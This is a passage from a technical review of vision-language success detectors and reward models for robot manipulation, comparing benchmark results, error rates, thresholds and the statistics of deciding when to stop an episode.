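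For testing, Lee and colleagues held back tasks that do not occur in the training set and had a person check every example, which left 2,831. They scored each model by mean absolute error, the average distance between its grade and the correct one. Of 22 models, the larger RoboReward came first with 0.665, ahead of GPT-5 mini (0.691) and GPT-5 (0.811), both from August 2025. The smaller RoboReward came fourth with 0.845. Without the extra training, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL scored 0.892. The larger RoboReward did much worse on recordings of a two-armed robot from the University of Tokyo, where its error was 1.394.

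To find out which training data mattered, Lee and colleagues retrained the smaller model without some of it. Its error rose from 0.845 to 1.075 without the shortened videos and to 1.450 without any edited failures. On the RoboArena part of the test, where the failures are real, the corresponding errors were 0.806, 0.813 and 0.797, so the edited failures made practically no difference there. Lee and colleagues suggest this is because RoboArena uses a single type of robot, while the edited examples add all the others. That is plausible, but the failures in the rest of the test were made by the same editing process as those in training. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning to recognise edited failures, such as a video that stops before a competent robot has finished, which look different from real ones, such as a robot fumbling the handle.

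Mean absolute error is also only a rough guide to how well the model would detect success. If only a 5 counts as success, giving a 5 to an attempt that deserves a 4 is a false positive, while giving a 2 to one that deserves a 1 is harmless, yet both add the same amount to the error. The relabelled instructions should teach the model to check which object the robot is handling, but *Robometer* found that RoboReward gave top marks for the wrong object in cluttered scenes.

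Google DeepMind trained Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 on robot data to make it good at estimating progress. It came 11th of the 22 models with an error of 0.906, about the same as the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.902. When Lee and colleagues used it as the reward for a physical arm learning to open a drawer, the arm's success rate rose from 10% to 45%, compared with 80% for the larger RoboReward model and 90% when a person gave the reward. These results may not hold for later versions.

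### Robometer: comparing attempts

Editing a successful attempt produces an example whose grade is roughly known. A real failure is harder to label. If a robot half-opens a drawer, loses its grip and knocks the drawer shut, someone would have to score its progress moment by moment. *Robometer* avoids this by asking the model which of two attempts is better. A successful attempt ranks above a failed one at the same task, so nobody has to score the failure.

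The training set, RBM-1M, holds over a million recordings from 21 robot platforms. It combines expert demonstrations, videos of people, simulated episodes and failed attempts. The base model is again a Qwen3-VL, with 4 billion parameters. During training it receives the instruction and two videos of eight frames each, along with special markers. A marker after each frame of one video holds what the model has inferred from that frame and the earlier ones. Two small networks use it to estimate progress and the probability of success. A third network uses a marker at the end, which has access to both videos, to predict which attempt better follows the instruction.

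The progress target for frame t of a T-frame demonstration is t/T, so the fourth of eight frames gets 0.5. The network assigns probabilities to ten bins between 0 and 1, and the program takes their probability-weighted average as the progress estimate. The training loss is the sum of the progress, success and preference losses.

Pairs of videos come from three sources:

- Two attempts at the same task that ended differently, such as a demonstration and a failure.
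- Two videos of different tasks, with the instruction for only one of them. The video that doesn't match the instruction gets a progress target of 0 throughout.
- A demonstration and a partly rewound copy. The copy plays forward and then backward, or backward from the start, and its progress targets fall during the reversed part.

The rewound copy of the drawer video shows the drawer opening and then sliding shut. Its images also appear in the original, so the model has to use their order to tell the two videos apart. Rewinding can only undo what the demonstrator did, so it can't produce a video of a bent handle or an arm grasping the wrong drawer.

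The designers removed parts of the training recipe and found that comparisons mattered a great deal. On recordings from laboratories outside the training set, they measured how well the final progress score ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts, on a scale from −1 to 1. The model scored 0.31 with progress training alone, 0.54 with comparisons added, and 0.64 when the comparisons included real failures. The average gap in final score between a success and a failure grew from 0.08 to 0.32. This is still modest on a scale from 0 to 1, which helps to explain why the model has a separate output for success instead of a cut-off on progress.

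### What a last-frame label teaches

In the labels for the success output, the last frame of a demonstration counts as success and every earlier frame does not. Nobody has to watch the video to label it, but this rule defines "finished" as the moment the demonstrator stopped recording, which is not always the moment the drawer opened.

Suppose the drawer is open by the sixth of eight frames, and the arm lets go and backs away in the last two. Frames six and seven are labeled "not complete" even though they show an open drawer, so the withdrawn arm best distinguishes the last frame from the others. A detector that relies on the arm's position could miss an open drawer while the gripper still holds the handle, and could too easily classify a shut drawer as open once the arm has backed away. The mismatched instructions and failed attempts in the training set should reduce this problem somewhat,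 since some of them also end with a withdrawn arm.

*Robometer* addresses recordings that continue after the task ends. Its designers looked at ten recordings from each data source to determine where the task really ended. This corrects for a laboratory that habitually stops recording late, but probably not for variation between individual recordings.

The balance of the labels has its own effect. Seven frames in eight are negatives, and training gives the rarer label more weight to compensate. Suppose the weights exactly cancel the seven-to-one ratio, and take a group of frames that look alike to the model, of which a share f carries the success label. The score that minimises the loss for this group is

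7f / (7f + 1 − f)

If an open drawer appears in the last two frames of each recording, f is one half and the score is 0.88. Without the weighting, the score would be 0.5, and a detector with a threshold of 0.6 would never accept an open drawer. The weighting also raises the scores of doubtful frames. If one in five frames with the gripper on a barely open drawer is the last of its recording, such frames score 0.64 and pass the same threshold. These numbers illustrate the effect but not its actual size, because the real model can use earlier frames to distinguish many frames that look alike.

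Du and colleagues had human raters mark the point of success, then counted every later frame as success too unless the robot undid the task. A detector trained this way learns that an opened drawer is open both before and after the arm leaves.

### Demo2Reward: rewriting the question

Demo2Reward, the method in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, makes a vision-language model stricter without retraining it, by searching for a better instruction. It needs 3 to 10 successful demonstrations in which a person has labelled each step as finished or unfinished.

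The program first cuts each demonstration into clips that all start at the beginning and end one step later each time, so a demonstration of 100 steps gives 100 clips. The detector judges every clip using the current instruction. A second model, which the paper calls the meta-critic, receives the instruction along with examples of the detector's mistakes and proposes a new wording. If the new wording scores higher on the clips, it replaces the old one. This happens 100 times. The score is

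(share of unfinished clips rejected) + 0.01 × (share of finished clips accepted)

so a false positive costs far more than a missed success. In a simulated task of moving a can, the original instruction led the detector to accept every finished clip and 26.1% of the unfinished ones, which gives a score of 0.749. The best new instruction accepted 68.8% of the finished clips and none of the unfinished ones, for a score of 1.007.

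An instruction that makes the detector always output "no" would score exactly 1, only 0.007 less. The search does reach such instructions, and it rarely moves on from them. The remedy is to run the search several times from different starting points and keep the best result. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* specifies ten runs per task, five for each of two meta-critic models. Each run takes between one and a half and four hours, and all of them take place before the robot starts learning.

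The best-performing instructions are longer and more literal than the originals. They describe what objects look like ("a gray circular object"), specify where objects must end up relative to each other, and list details to ignore, such as a slight rotation. One calls a blue stick red, apparently because of how the gripper looks against it. The detector judged the clips better with this wording, though a person would consider it an error.

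The fall from 26.1% to zero was measured on the same clips that guided the search, which came from three demonstrations. All the unfinished clips are early parts of successful attempts, so the search could not penalise an instruction that accepts the wrong object. The better evidence is that in simulation, policies learned more from the new instructions than from the originals, and on the physical lid-and-pot task they did about as well as with a manually defined success criterion. The physical result comes from one task with three training runs. The detector also judged each attempt only once, at the end, so these experiments don't show how well it would work if it could stop the robot during an attempt.

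### RoboJev: a tuned judge and its untuned original

In October 2026, Chen, an independent researcher, released RoboJev, an open model with 27 billion parameters. It takes ten evenly spaced frames from the main camera, plus the last frame from any other camera, and estimates the probability that the robot had completed the instruction by the end. Chen trained it on 52,598 recorded attempts, more than half of them from RBM-1M. Another 10,216 are recordings that hobbyists and laboratories had shared publicly without reliable labels. GPT-6 Astra and another OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, labeled these, and Chen kept only the recordings on which both were confident and agreed, a filter that would not remove mistakes the two models share.

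Chen added shortened videos and mismatched instructions as extra examples of failure, as Lee and colleagues had, but gave them half weight because some are mislabelled. For example, a shortened video may still show a finished task if the instruction asks for little. For part of the data, training also penalised RoboJev for departing from the answers of JEV-27B-VL, the model it started from. This was meant to preserve the original model's general ability while adding skill with robots.

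The results make it possible to compare the two directly, since Chen ran both on the same images. The table gives balanced accuracy.

| Detector | Images | SO-101 arm, 268 attempts | Unfamiliar labs and robots, 459 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJev | Ten, plus final views | 95.2% | 78.2% |
| JEV-27B-VL | Ten, plus final views | 88.1% | 79.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Four | 93.3% | 77.8% |

Tuning raised the score by seven points on a robot arm that was in the training data, but not on unfamiliar arms. Even on the familiar arm, most of the gain came from familiar tasks. On the two tasks that Chen had kept out of training, RoboJev scored 92.5%, the same model before tuning 91.3% and Astra 96.3%, although these scores are based on only 80 attempts. Luo had found the same pattern with MiniGPT-4, but with much lower scores. Chen had looked at the test sets while developing the model, so the figures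 may be slightly optimistic.

The penalty for moving away from the original seems to have helped. On the unfamiliar recordings, a random success scored higher than a random failure 89% of the time with the penalty and 85% without it, based on one training run each. This measure compares detectors without requiring a choice of threshold. With only final frames as input, the figure was 78%, so for many of these tasks the last image alone doesn't show whether the task is done.

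RoboJev's probabilities were also less accurate on the unfamiliar recordings. They differed from the actual success rates by about 15 percentage points on average, mostly because they were too low, compared with about 3 points on the SO-101 arm. A threshold that works in one laboratory may therefore reject many real successes in another, and Chen recommends setting it with labelled attempts from the place where the detector will be used.

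RoboJev takes about 0.26 seconds to reach a verdict on a high-end graphics processor. An arm that acts 30 times a second takes around eight steps in that time, so a verdict on the drawer describes it as it was around eight steps earlier. Chen built RoboJev to judge recorded attempts and hasn't yet measured what happens when a policy learns from its verdicts.

One of Chen's test sets consists of 200 publicly shared recordings that one person labelled by eye. In 65 of them, that person could not tell whether the robot had succeeded. Chen left these out of the accuracy figures, but a detector on a working robot has to return a number for such scenes.

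## How often the detectors are right on real attempts

Developers usually test a success detector on recordings that resemble its training data, which can overstate its accuracy. Chen's RoboJev, for example, was much less accurate on recordings from unfamiliar laboratories than on recordings of an arm from its training data. Two benchmarks from 2026 compare many detectors on recordings that mostly come from other groups. In one, detectors give a single verdict on each finished attempt. The other also tests whether a detector's score rises and falls with the state of the task while the robot is working.

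### Thirteen detectors on 2,197 attempts

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) contains 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, 12 real and two simulated. Each attempt comes with the instruction, a video and the source's label of success or failure. Two of the sources have only images from the start and end instead of video. About three quarters of the failures were unplanned and happened while a policy or a person was controlling the robot arm. For most of the rest, someone staged a mistake or edited a successful recording into a failure.

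Thirteen detectors judged whether each attempt had succeeded. Each detector's score is its balanced accuracy on each source, averaged over the 13 sources that contain both successes and failures. Gemini 3 Flash, a general-purpose Google model from 2025, scored highest at 0.77. The open model Gemma-4-31B followed at 0.75, and GPT-4o scored 0.69. The weakest detector scored 0.50, the same as guessing.

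Accuracy varies widely between the sources that make up the average. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.90 on one source and 0.60 on two others. Lee and colleagues found similar variation on their five-point scale, where GPT-5's grades were off by an average of 0.28 points for one group of recordings and 1.37 for another. An engineer therefore can't infer a detector's accuracy on a particular robot from its average.

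Faulty labels may explain some of the 23% shortfall. Navasardyan and colleagues inspected about a quarter of the attempts by hand and replaced those with wrong or ambiguous labels, but they mostly relied on the sources' labels for the rest. In one source, a single frame marked as anomalous makes the whole attempt a failure, so an attempt in which the robot fumbles and then finishes the task may count as a failure. The panel also lacks the strongest models of late 2026. That may matter less than one would expect, since GPT-6 Astra scored hardly higher than 0.77 on Chen's recordings from unfamiliar laboratories. However, those were different attempts, and Astra had only four images of each.

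### Tuned detectors against their originals

Five of the 13 detectors were general-purpose models that developers had tuned to judge robot attempts. Navasardyan and colleagues also ran the untuned versions with the same prompts and videos. All five tuned detectors had a lower average than their originals.

| Tuned detector | Original model | Tuned | Original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian | InternVL3-8B | 0.627 | 0.629 |
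| RoboReward-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.619 | 0.675 |
| ViFailback-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.587 | 0.675 |
| RoboFAC-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.514 | 0.555 |
| FailSense-Calvin-3B | PaliGemma2-3B | 0.503 | 0.506 |

Two of these gaps are too small to mean anything, but Guardian's near-tie with the original combines gains on some sources with losses on others. On two benchmarks that Guardian's own developers had published, it scored 0.742 and 0.850, against 0.578 and 0.560 for the original. On the other 11 sources, it averaged 0.596 and the original 0.639. Tuning seems to have made Guardian much better at judging one kind of recording and somewhat worse at judging others.

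The RoboReward result is harder to reconcile with the earlier evidence, because Lee and colleagues found that tuning made the same Qwen model's grades more accurate. FailBench includes 100 clips from their test set, half graded 5, the top grade, and half graded 2 or 3. The tuned and untuned models both scored 0.71 on these clips. The sample is small, but it suggests that tuning improved the model's grades without improving its verdicts on whether the task was finished.

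RoboReward was still useful as a reward on a physical arm. When Lee and colleagues trained a policy to put a toy monkey on a towel, RoboReward's grades raised its success rate from 5% to 50%. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 raised it only to 10%, one extra success in 20 trials. Rewards from a person raised it to 75%. Lee and colleagues attribute part of the gap between model and human rewards to the models' grading errors. They didn't try the untuned Qwen model as a reward, so the experiment doesn't contradict FailBench.

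Tuning can make a model much more accurate when the failed attempts in its training data come from the policy it will later judge. In *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff*, Sudhakar, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran policies several times from the same starting conditions and collected both successes and failures. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model to pick which of two frames showed more progress. On held-out attempts, it was right 93.6% of the time in simulation and 90.0% on real-robot data. Gemini 3, without tuning, was right 54.7% and 55.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

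Comparing these frames is harder than recognizing a completed task. The two frames could be a fraction of a second apart, or could show the same moment in a success and a failure that had started out alike. Including real failures in the training data mattered most for the second kind of pair, where a version that Sudhakar and colleagues trained only on successes lost 26% of its accuracy.

### What 77% means when successes are rare

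Suppose a detector accepts 77% of successes and rejects 77% of failures, and a policy succeeds in 5% of its attempts. Out of 2,000 attempts, 100 succeed, and the detector accepts 77 of them. It also accepts 23% of the 1,900 failures, which is 437 attempts. Of the 514 attempts it accepts, only 77, or about 15%, are successes.

If the same policy succeeded half the time, the detector would accept 770 of 1,000 successes and 230 of 1,000 failures, and 77% of its positive verdicts would be true. The detector is no better in the second case. There are simply fewer failures for it to accept by mistake. In general, the share of positive verdicts that are true is

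s × a / (s × a + (1 − s) × (1 − r))

where s is the policy's success rate, a is the share of successes that the detector accepts and r is the share of failures that it rejects. A policy at the start of training is usually closer to the 5% case.

This calculation assumes that both rates are 77%. A balanced accuracy of 0.77 fixes only their average, which very different pairs can share:

| Successes accepted | Failures rejected | Positive verdicts that are true, at 5% success | At 50% success |
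|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 55% | 10% | 69% |
| 77% | 77% | 15% | 77% |
| 55% | 99% | 74% | 98% |

The detector in the bottom row misses nearly half of the real successes, but it is by far the safest of the three for a weak policy when a positive verdict ends the attempt and triggers the reward. Choosing a detector for that use requires knowing both how often it misses successes and how often it accepts failures.

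A detector's ordinary accuracy can be much higher than its balanced accuracy, as it is for RoboFAC-7B. On the 60 FailBench attempts that come from its developers' own benchmark, RoboFAC-7B correctly rejected all 30 failures but accepted only 2 of the 30 successes, for a balanced accuracy of 0.533. Its developers had reported an ordinary accuracy of 80.6% on a test set with 960 failures and 244 successes, where a program that always answered "failure" would have scored 79.7%. Navasardyan and colleagues applied the two rates measured on FailBench to that mix and got 81.1%, close to the reported figure.

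The stronger general models tend to err in the other direction, by accepting failed attempts. One FailBench source consists of 30 scripted kitchen attempts that all fail. Gemini 3 Flash recognised 12 as failures in the main comparison, and 17 in a later run with settings meant to make its answers as repeatable as possible. Gemma-4-31B recognised 22 in the main comparison, roughly in line with its average. Thirty attempts are too few to estimate a false positive rate precisely, but both of Gemini's results are far worse than its average of 0.77 would suggest.

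### Contact is harder to judge than movement

Gemma-4-31B writes out its reasoning before it answers, so Navasardyan and colleagues could look for the source of its errors. They read the reasoning for a small share of the errors, without a fixed protocol, so their findings are examples, not measured rates. Gemma usually detected when a robot had handled the wrong object, but it more often missed a grasp that slipped or a gripper that had closed on nothing.

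In one recording, an apple falls from the gripper after about a minute and never reaches the bowl, yet Gemma's reasoning describes the apple as clearly visible inside the bowl. In another, some grapes appear to be between the gripper's jaws from one camera angle, but two other images in the same input show them on the table. Gemma classified both attempts as successes. When the images were ambiguous, it usually output "success".

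Having a detector reason for longer doesn't look like an easy way to make it more accurate. Gemma wrote an average of 1,868 characters of reasoning when it was wrong and 1,464 when it was right. It may have written more because those attempts were harder to judge, but the extra reasoning wasn't enough to get them right.

All 13 detectors did badly on contact-rich assembly, where a person steers a real robot arm to fit and remove parts on a task board. The best score in the main comparison was 0.60 and the average was 0.52. In a picture of the whole workspace, a fully seated peg may differ from a partly seated one by only a few dozen pixels.

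Navasardyan and colleagues therefore tried cropping the images. One model received four frames and the instruction, and drew a rectangle around the region that would show whether the task was complete. A second model judged only that region. With Gemini 3 Flash in both roles, average balanced accuracy rose from 0.773 to 0.797. Cropping corrected 223 verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong. Blacking out everything outside the rectangle helped about as much as cropping, and enlarging the crop added nothing, so the benefit probably came from removing distractions.

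The gain is real but small. Switching to the more repeatable settings alone had raised Gemma's average from 0.751 to 0.768. On the assembly attempts, the best combination of cropping or masking reached 0.65.

These low scores leave it unclear whether the pictures lack the necessary information or the models fail to use it. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (Bedi, 2026) separates the two questions in simulation, where a two-armed robot either passes a cube from one hand to the other or inserts a peg into a socket. A scripted controller performed both tasks while Bedi slightly shifted and turned the objects and varied their friction, so that some attempts failed for physical reasons.

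For each task, Bedi kept 500 attempts that a crude check of the robot's own joint readings had flagged as successes. The simulator's record showed that 48% of the cube attempts and 32% of the peg attempts had actually failed. Bedi then tested two small classifiers for detecting these false successes. One used 39 statistics on joint speed. The other used the object's horizontal position, vertical position and area in pixels in the final camera image.

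| Task | False successes caught from joint motion | False successes caught from the final image |
|---|---|---|
| Passing the cube | 97% | 99% |
| Inserting the peg | 65% | 94% |

For the peg, the joint-motion classifier also rejected 19% of the real successes, while the image classifier rejected 1%. Bedi calls the joint-motion figures optimistic upper bounds. In the cube task, the average readings for successful and failed attempts differed at the start by only about one part in a thousand, which sensor noise on a real arm would hide. In the peg task, the controller knew the peg's true position and adjusted the arm to it, so the joint movements contained a clue that might be absent under a learned policy.

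The final image can therefore contain nearly everything needed to tell whether a peg is seated. But Bedi's peg attempts failed in only one way, in a clean rendered scene, and the classifier was trained on that same task, so the study doesn't show that a general model could extract the same information from a real camera. Four of FailBench's sources also recorded force or sound, which might reveal contact more directly, but none of the 13 detectors used either.

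### Four kinds of hard case

Liang and colleagues built RRM-Bench-1K, a benchmark that accompanies their survey, to examine how a detector's score changes during an attempt, which a verdict on the finished attempt doesn't show. It holds 1,117 videos of learned policies carrying out 52 tasks on five kinds of real robot, with up to three cameras per attempt. Annotators marked when the robot met each condition of the task and when a condition it had met no longer held. They also labelled whether each camera view showed enough to judge the task.

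The benchmark deliberately concentrates four kinds of case in which the usual signs of success are misleading:

| Hard case | Example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Motion without effect | The robot goes through the motion of watering a plant, but the plant gets no water. | A lower score than for an attempt that waters the plant |
| Broken constraint | The robot places a product neatly in the wrong basket. | A lower score than for the right basket |
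| Success later lost | The robot puts a book on a shelf, then sweeps the shelf off the table. | A score that falls when the shelf does |
| Decisive view hidden | The robot puts a bottle opener in a drawer while the wrist camera faces the drawer front. | A report that the view is insufficient |

Liang and colleagues ran 27 evaluators on the videos. Not all of these are success detectors, since many return a progress estimate. Seven are general vision-language models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, which are newer than anything in FailBench's panel.

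### Ranking finished attempts

The strongest evaluators were good at ranking whole attempts. In 28 tasks, the recorded attempts differed in how much the robot had completed by the end. GPT-6.1 Sol gave the highest final score to the most complete attempt in 85% of these tasks, and Flora-Rewarder, a specialised model, did so in 75%. TOPReward did so in 38%, below the 44% that choosing at random would achieve.

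The detectors' final scores also worked as a filter for successful attempts. Liang and colleagues kept only the tenth of attempts that each detector scored highest. All of Robometer's selections were fully complete, compared with 93% of RoboReward's and 87% of GPT-6.1 Sol's. But 47% of a random selection would also have been complete. If only 5% of the attempts were successes, half of the top tenth would be failures even with a perfect ranking.

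Liang and colleagues took 34 failed attempts in which the agent moved without effect or broke a constraint, and counted how many received a final score at or above the median for completed attempts at the same task. The share was 3% for Flora-Rewarder, 6% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 9% for Robometer, but 50% for VLAC-Cut and 72% for VLAC-8B, two other specialised models. The median is a strict cut-off because about half of the real successes fall below it. A lower threshold would accept more of these failures.

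Robometer's 9% on RRM-Bench-1K also contrasts with its results in *CriticHack*, where Robometer accepted most of the wrong-drawer failures. The two evaluations use different cut-offs and different kinds of attempts. The policies in *CriticHack* had trained against Robometer's scores, whereas RRM-Bench-1K uses recordings from a platform for testing robot policies.

### Following gains and losses

The scores were much less reliable during an attempt. Liang and colleagues sampled the videos once a second and kept the 17,381 steps at which the state of the task had changed, including 1,702 at which it had got worse. They counted an evaluator as right if its score moved in the same direction as the change.

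When GPT-6.1 Sol received two neighbouring frames at a time, it caught 36% of the setbacks, and about a third of the setbacks it reported were real. When it received the whole sequence, it caught only 24%, but 74% of those it reported were real. RoboReward caught 4%, since a five-point grade rarely changes from one second to the next. One specialised model caught 75%, but only 7% of those it reported were real.

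These figures probably understate the evaluators' accuracy somewhat. Half of the setbacks mark the end of a failed try, when the robot loses the provisional credit it received under the labelling rules while it was trying. If an evaluator never gave that credit, its score stays steady when the try fails, and the test counts this as a miss.

That explanation doesn't apply to drops and failed releases, which make up another 41% of the setbacks, yet the general models caught at most 39% of them when they received the whole sequence. They were worse at noticing that an object had landed in the wrong place, catching at most 6% of those errors with the whole sequence and between 4% and 35% with pairs of frames. To recognize that an object is in the wrong basket, a model has to check the instruction, whereas a drop looks like a setback in any task. These results are consistent with the finding that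 GPT-6.1 Sol gave few failed attempts a high final score, because a model can raise its score at the moment of a mistake and still reject the attempt at the end.

The robot undid something it had achieved in only 66 of the setbacks. The best of the Robo-Dopamine models, which compare pairs of states, detected 68% of these. Robometer detected 55%, VLAC-Cut 15% and RoboReward none. All 66 come from seven attempts, so the ranking could easily change with more recordings.

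Many evaluators' scores seem to track elapsed time rather than the state of the task. Liang and colleagues looked at 131 attempts that had a setback or ended unfinished. For 17 of the 27 evaluators, the score matched elapsed time more closely than the state of the task in most of these attempts. A common test of progress estimates misses this fault because it measures how steadily the score rises over successful videos, so a program that ignores the video and reports the elapsed time gets a perfect mark.

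### Hidden views and extra cameras

A camera can miss the decisive moment. In the drawer example, Claude Opus 5.5 scored the finished attempt 1.00 from the front camera and 0.04 from the wrist camera. A detector that relied on the wrist camera would produce a false negative.

Liang and colleagues tested 26 evaluators on partial and sufficient views of the same attempts. They measured each evaluator's F1 score, which combines the share of events caught with the share of reports that are right, and averaged it over gains and setbacks. For 24 of the 26, the score was lower on the partial views, by up to 0.129.

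None of the evaluators could report that a view was insufficient, partly because of how the test was set up. The specialised models always return a number, and the instructions for the general models required an answer, which for pairs of frames had to be "closer" or "further". On 22 videos that showed nothing of the task, six of the seven general models chose "closer" for 55% to 99% of the pairs. When the same models scored whole sequences, their scores hardly changed, which is about the best response the format allowed. So the models may have some ability to recognise a useless view, even though the usual question doesn't reveal it. But a score that stays low still looks the same as a verdict of "not complete".

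Using three camera views instead of one raised the F1 scores of the four Robo-Dopamine models by 0.072 to 0.101 and that of SOLE-R1 by 0.048. On videos from three synchronised cameras, all five evaluators did better with a poor main view plus the other two views than with a good view alone. Part of Robo-Dopamine's gain may come from the test setup, because its models have separate inputs for three cameras and the single-camera test filled all three with the same picture.

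Results also depend on how the camera views are combined. Flora-Rewarder did no better with the views tiled into one image than with a single camera. GPT-6.1 Sol's score rose from 0.635 to 0.727 when it compared pairs of moments from three angles, which also beat a majority vote over its three single-camera answers. With whole sequences, the majority vote beat showing the model all the views together for all four general models in that comparison.

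The result also depended on which camera came first. When Liang and colleagues swapped the main camera on 18 attempts, each of the seven evaluators that took several views changed its answers more often than when it was rerun on identical input. A detector tested with the side camera as its main view may therefore behave differently when the wrist camera is the main view, even though it receives the same pictures.

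## Turning a stream of scores into a decision to stop

A detector that judges finished videos gives one verdict per attempt. When a detector runs repeatedly during an attempt, its first positive verdict ends the episode. A detector can therefore judge finished videos well but still be poor at deciding when to stop. Liang and colleagues treat judging finished videos and deciding when to stop as separate abilities, because ranking attempts, shaping a policy and stopping place different demands on the same score.

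### Fifty chances to stop too early

Suppose the program checks the drawer five times a second, which makes 50 checks in a ten-second attempt. Let a be the chance that the detector wrongly accepts a shut drawer on any one check. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting through n checks without a false positive is (1 − a)ⁿ, so the chance of a false stop is

1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1%, the chance of at least one error in 50 independent checks is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. The table gives the chance for other error rates and numbers of checks. The last column is for checking at each of the drawer task's 300 steps.

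| Error rate per check | 10 checks | 50 checks | 300 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 26% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 95% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | over 99% |

To keep the chance of a false stop over 50 checks to about 5%, the detector needs an error rate of about 0.1% per check. To show with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 0.1%, an engineer would need to test it on at least about 3,000 independent images of shut drawers and find no errors.

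False stops are especially common with a weak policy, because an attempt that never succeeds goes through all 50 checks. Suppose a policy would open the drawer in 5% of its attempts, always at the halfway point. Out of 1,000 attempts, a detector with a 1% error rate per check would falsely stop about 375 of the 950 that were going to fail and 11 of the 50 that were going to succeed. Even if it recognised success in all 39 remaining attempts where the drawer opened, only those 39 of about 425 stops, or 9%, would be correct.

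Repeated checks increase the chance of a false positive but reduce the chance of missing a success altogether. A detector that recognises an open drawer only 55% of the time will detect it at least once in five independent checks 98% of the time. The missed checks delay stopping by up to a second. A detector that ends episodes should therefore be much stricter than one that judges each attempt once, as long as the finished state lasts long enough for several checks.

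### When the same mistake repeats

Neighbouring camera frames look almost alike, so a detector that misjudges one will often misjudge the next. The formula therefore overestimates the number of false stops. In the extreme case, the detector would be wrong on every check in 1% of attempts and right on every check in the others. The chance of a false stop would then be 1%, however often the program checked. Real detectors fall between this case and full independence.

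Requiring two positive verdicts in a row can reduce false stops. If each check has a 1% chance of a false positive and errors are independent, the chance that two given consecutive checks are both wrong is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. Fifty checks contain 49 such pairs, so the chance of a false stop falls from 39% to about 0.5%.

Requiring consecutive positives barely helps when the misleading view persists. Suppose the gripper rests on the handle of the shut drawer for two seconds in 5% of attempts, and the detector accepts that view throughout, giving ten positives in a row at five checks a second. Requiring two in a row removes most of the scattered errors, but all of these attempts still end early, just one check later than before. Preventing these stops would require 11 positives in a row, which would delay the end of a successful attempt by at least two seconds. Even that rule would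 fail if the misleading view came from an open top drawer, which stays open.

EvoHIL, the system that updates its classifier during training, requires two high-scoring frames in a row. If the frames are a tenth of a second apart, the arm has hardly moved between them, so the second frame adds little evidence. Spacing the two checks further apart would probably help more. So would requiring a high score from a second camera's view, since a pose that looks like a grasp from one side may look different from another.

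Requiring consecutive positives also delays or prevents correct stops. If each independent check of an open drawer returns a positive verdict with probability r, getting one positive takes 1/r checks on average, and getting two in a row takes (1 + r)/r². The average rises from 1.1 checks to 2.3 when r is 0.9, and from 1.8 to 5.1 when r is 0.55. A strict threshold lowers r, so combining one with a requirement for several positives can make a detector miss a success that lasts only briefly.

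### Where to set the threshold

In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured the benefits and drawbacks of a stricter threshold. Their system uses a video model to generate imagined robot attempts, then trains the policy on the successful ones along with successes from the real robot. A 4-billion-parameter vision-language model identifies the successes from 16 frames and a question about whether the robot completed the instruction. The vision-language model accepted too many failures when it answered yes or no directly, so Guo and colleagues counted an attempt as successful only if the model gave the word "yes" a probability above 0.8.

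They compared the two rules on 40 attempts that they had labelled by hand:

| | Direct yes or no | "Yes" probability above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Successes accepted | 15 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Successes missed | 7 of 22 | 12 of 22 |
| Failures accepted | 8 of 18 | 2 of 18 |
| Failures rejected | 10 of 18 | 16 of 18 |

The threshold removed six of the eight false positives but caused five more successes to be missed. The share of accepted attempts that were real successes rose from 65% to 83%. But the test included only 18 failures, so the new false positive rate of 11% is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 35%.

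Missing over half of the successes matters little in this system, because the video model can generate more. Guo and colleagues generated 500 imagined attempts per task in each round. After two rounds, the policy's average success rate was 86.8%, compared with 75.2% for a policy trained only on successes from the real robot. They varied the amount of generated data but not the threshold, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from stricter filtering.

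The same threshold could be far too lenient for ending an episode. If the detector wrongly accepted 11% of unfinished states on each of ten independent checks, it would stop 69% of attempts before they were finished. This is only an illustration, because the 11% comes from complete videos of failed attempts, and an early image of a shut drawer is probably easier to reject. Still, a threshold that works for sorting videos needs a new test before it controls a robot.

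A better test uses whole attempts instead of separate images. Liang and colleagues do this in SAFE, a monitor that uses a policy's internal features to estimate whether an attempt will fail. It raises an alarm when the failure score first crosses a threshold calibrated on successful attempts.

An engineer could instead calibrate the success threshold on failed attempts. The detector scores 99 failed robot attempts from start to finish, without being able to stop them. The engineer takes the highest score from each attempt and sets the threshold at the fifth-highest of these. If a new failed attempt comes from the same distribution, its highest score has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold.

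This works whether or not the errors are independent, because each attempt's highest score already reflects all the checks and any repeated mistakes. However, the threshold may have to be so high that many real successes never reach it. The 5% limit also stops holding once training changes the kinds of failure the policy produces, so the engineer has to collect new failures and recalibrate.

### How often to check and how long to wait

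Checking less often gives the detector fewer chances to make scattered errors. At one check per second, a ten-second attempt has ten checks, and a 1% error rate gives a false stop in about 10% of attempts instead of 39%. But the robot may continue for up to a second after opening the drawer, and if it pushes the drawer shut between checks, the detector misses the success. Checking less often also doesn't prevent errors caused by a misleading view that lasts longer than the gap between checks.

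A slow detector limits how often the program can check. At RoboJev's 0.26 seconds per verdict, one copy of the detector can make at most 38 checks in ten seconds, and the scene may have changed by the time each verdict arrives. Pausing the arm for each verdict would avoid this, but 20 checks would add about five seconds to the attempt, and some tasks, such as pouring, can't be paused partway through.

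A slow model is easier to use for calculating rewards than for deciding when to stop. Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, point out that their robots don't need the reward in real time, so much larger models could be used. Their training program calculates the rewards after an episode ends, but the decision to end it has to be made while the robot is moving. One compromise would be to use a small, fast detector for every check and pause the arm only when it detects success, so that a larger model can confirm the result.

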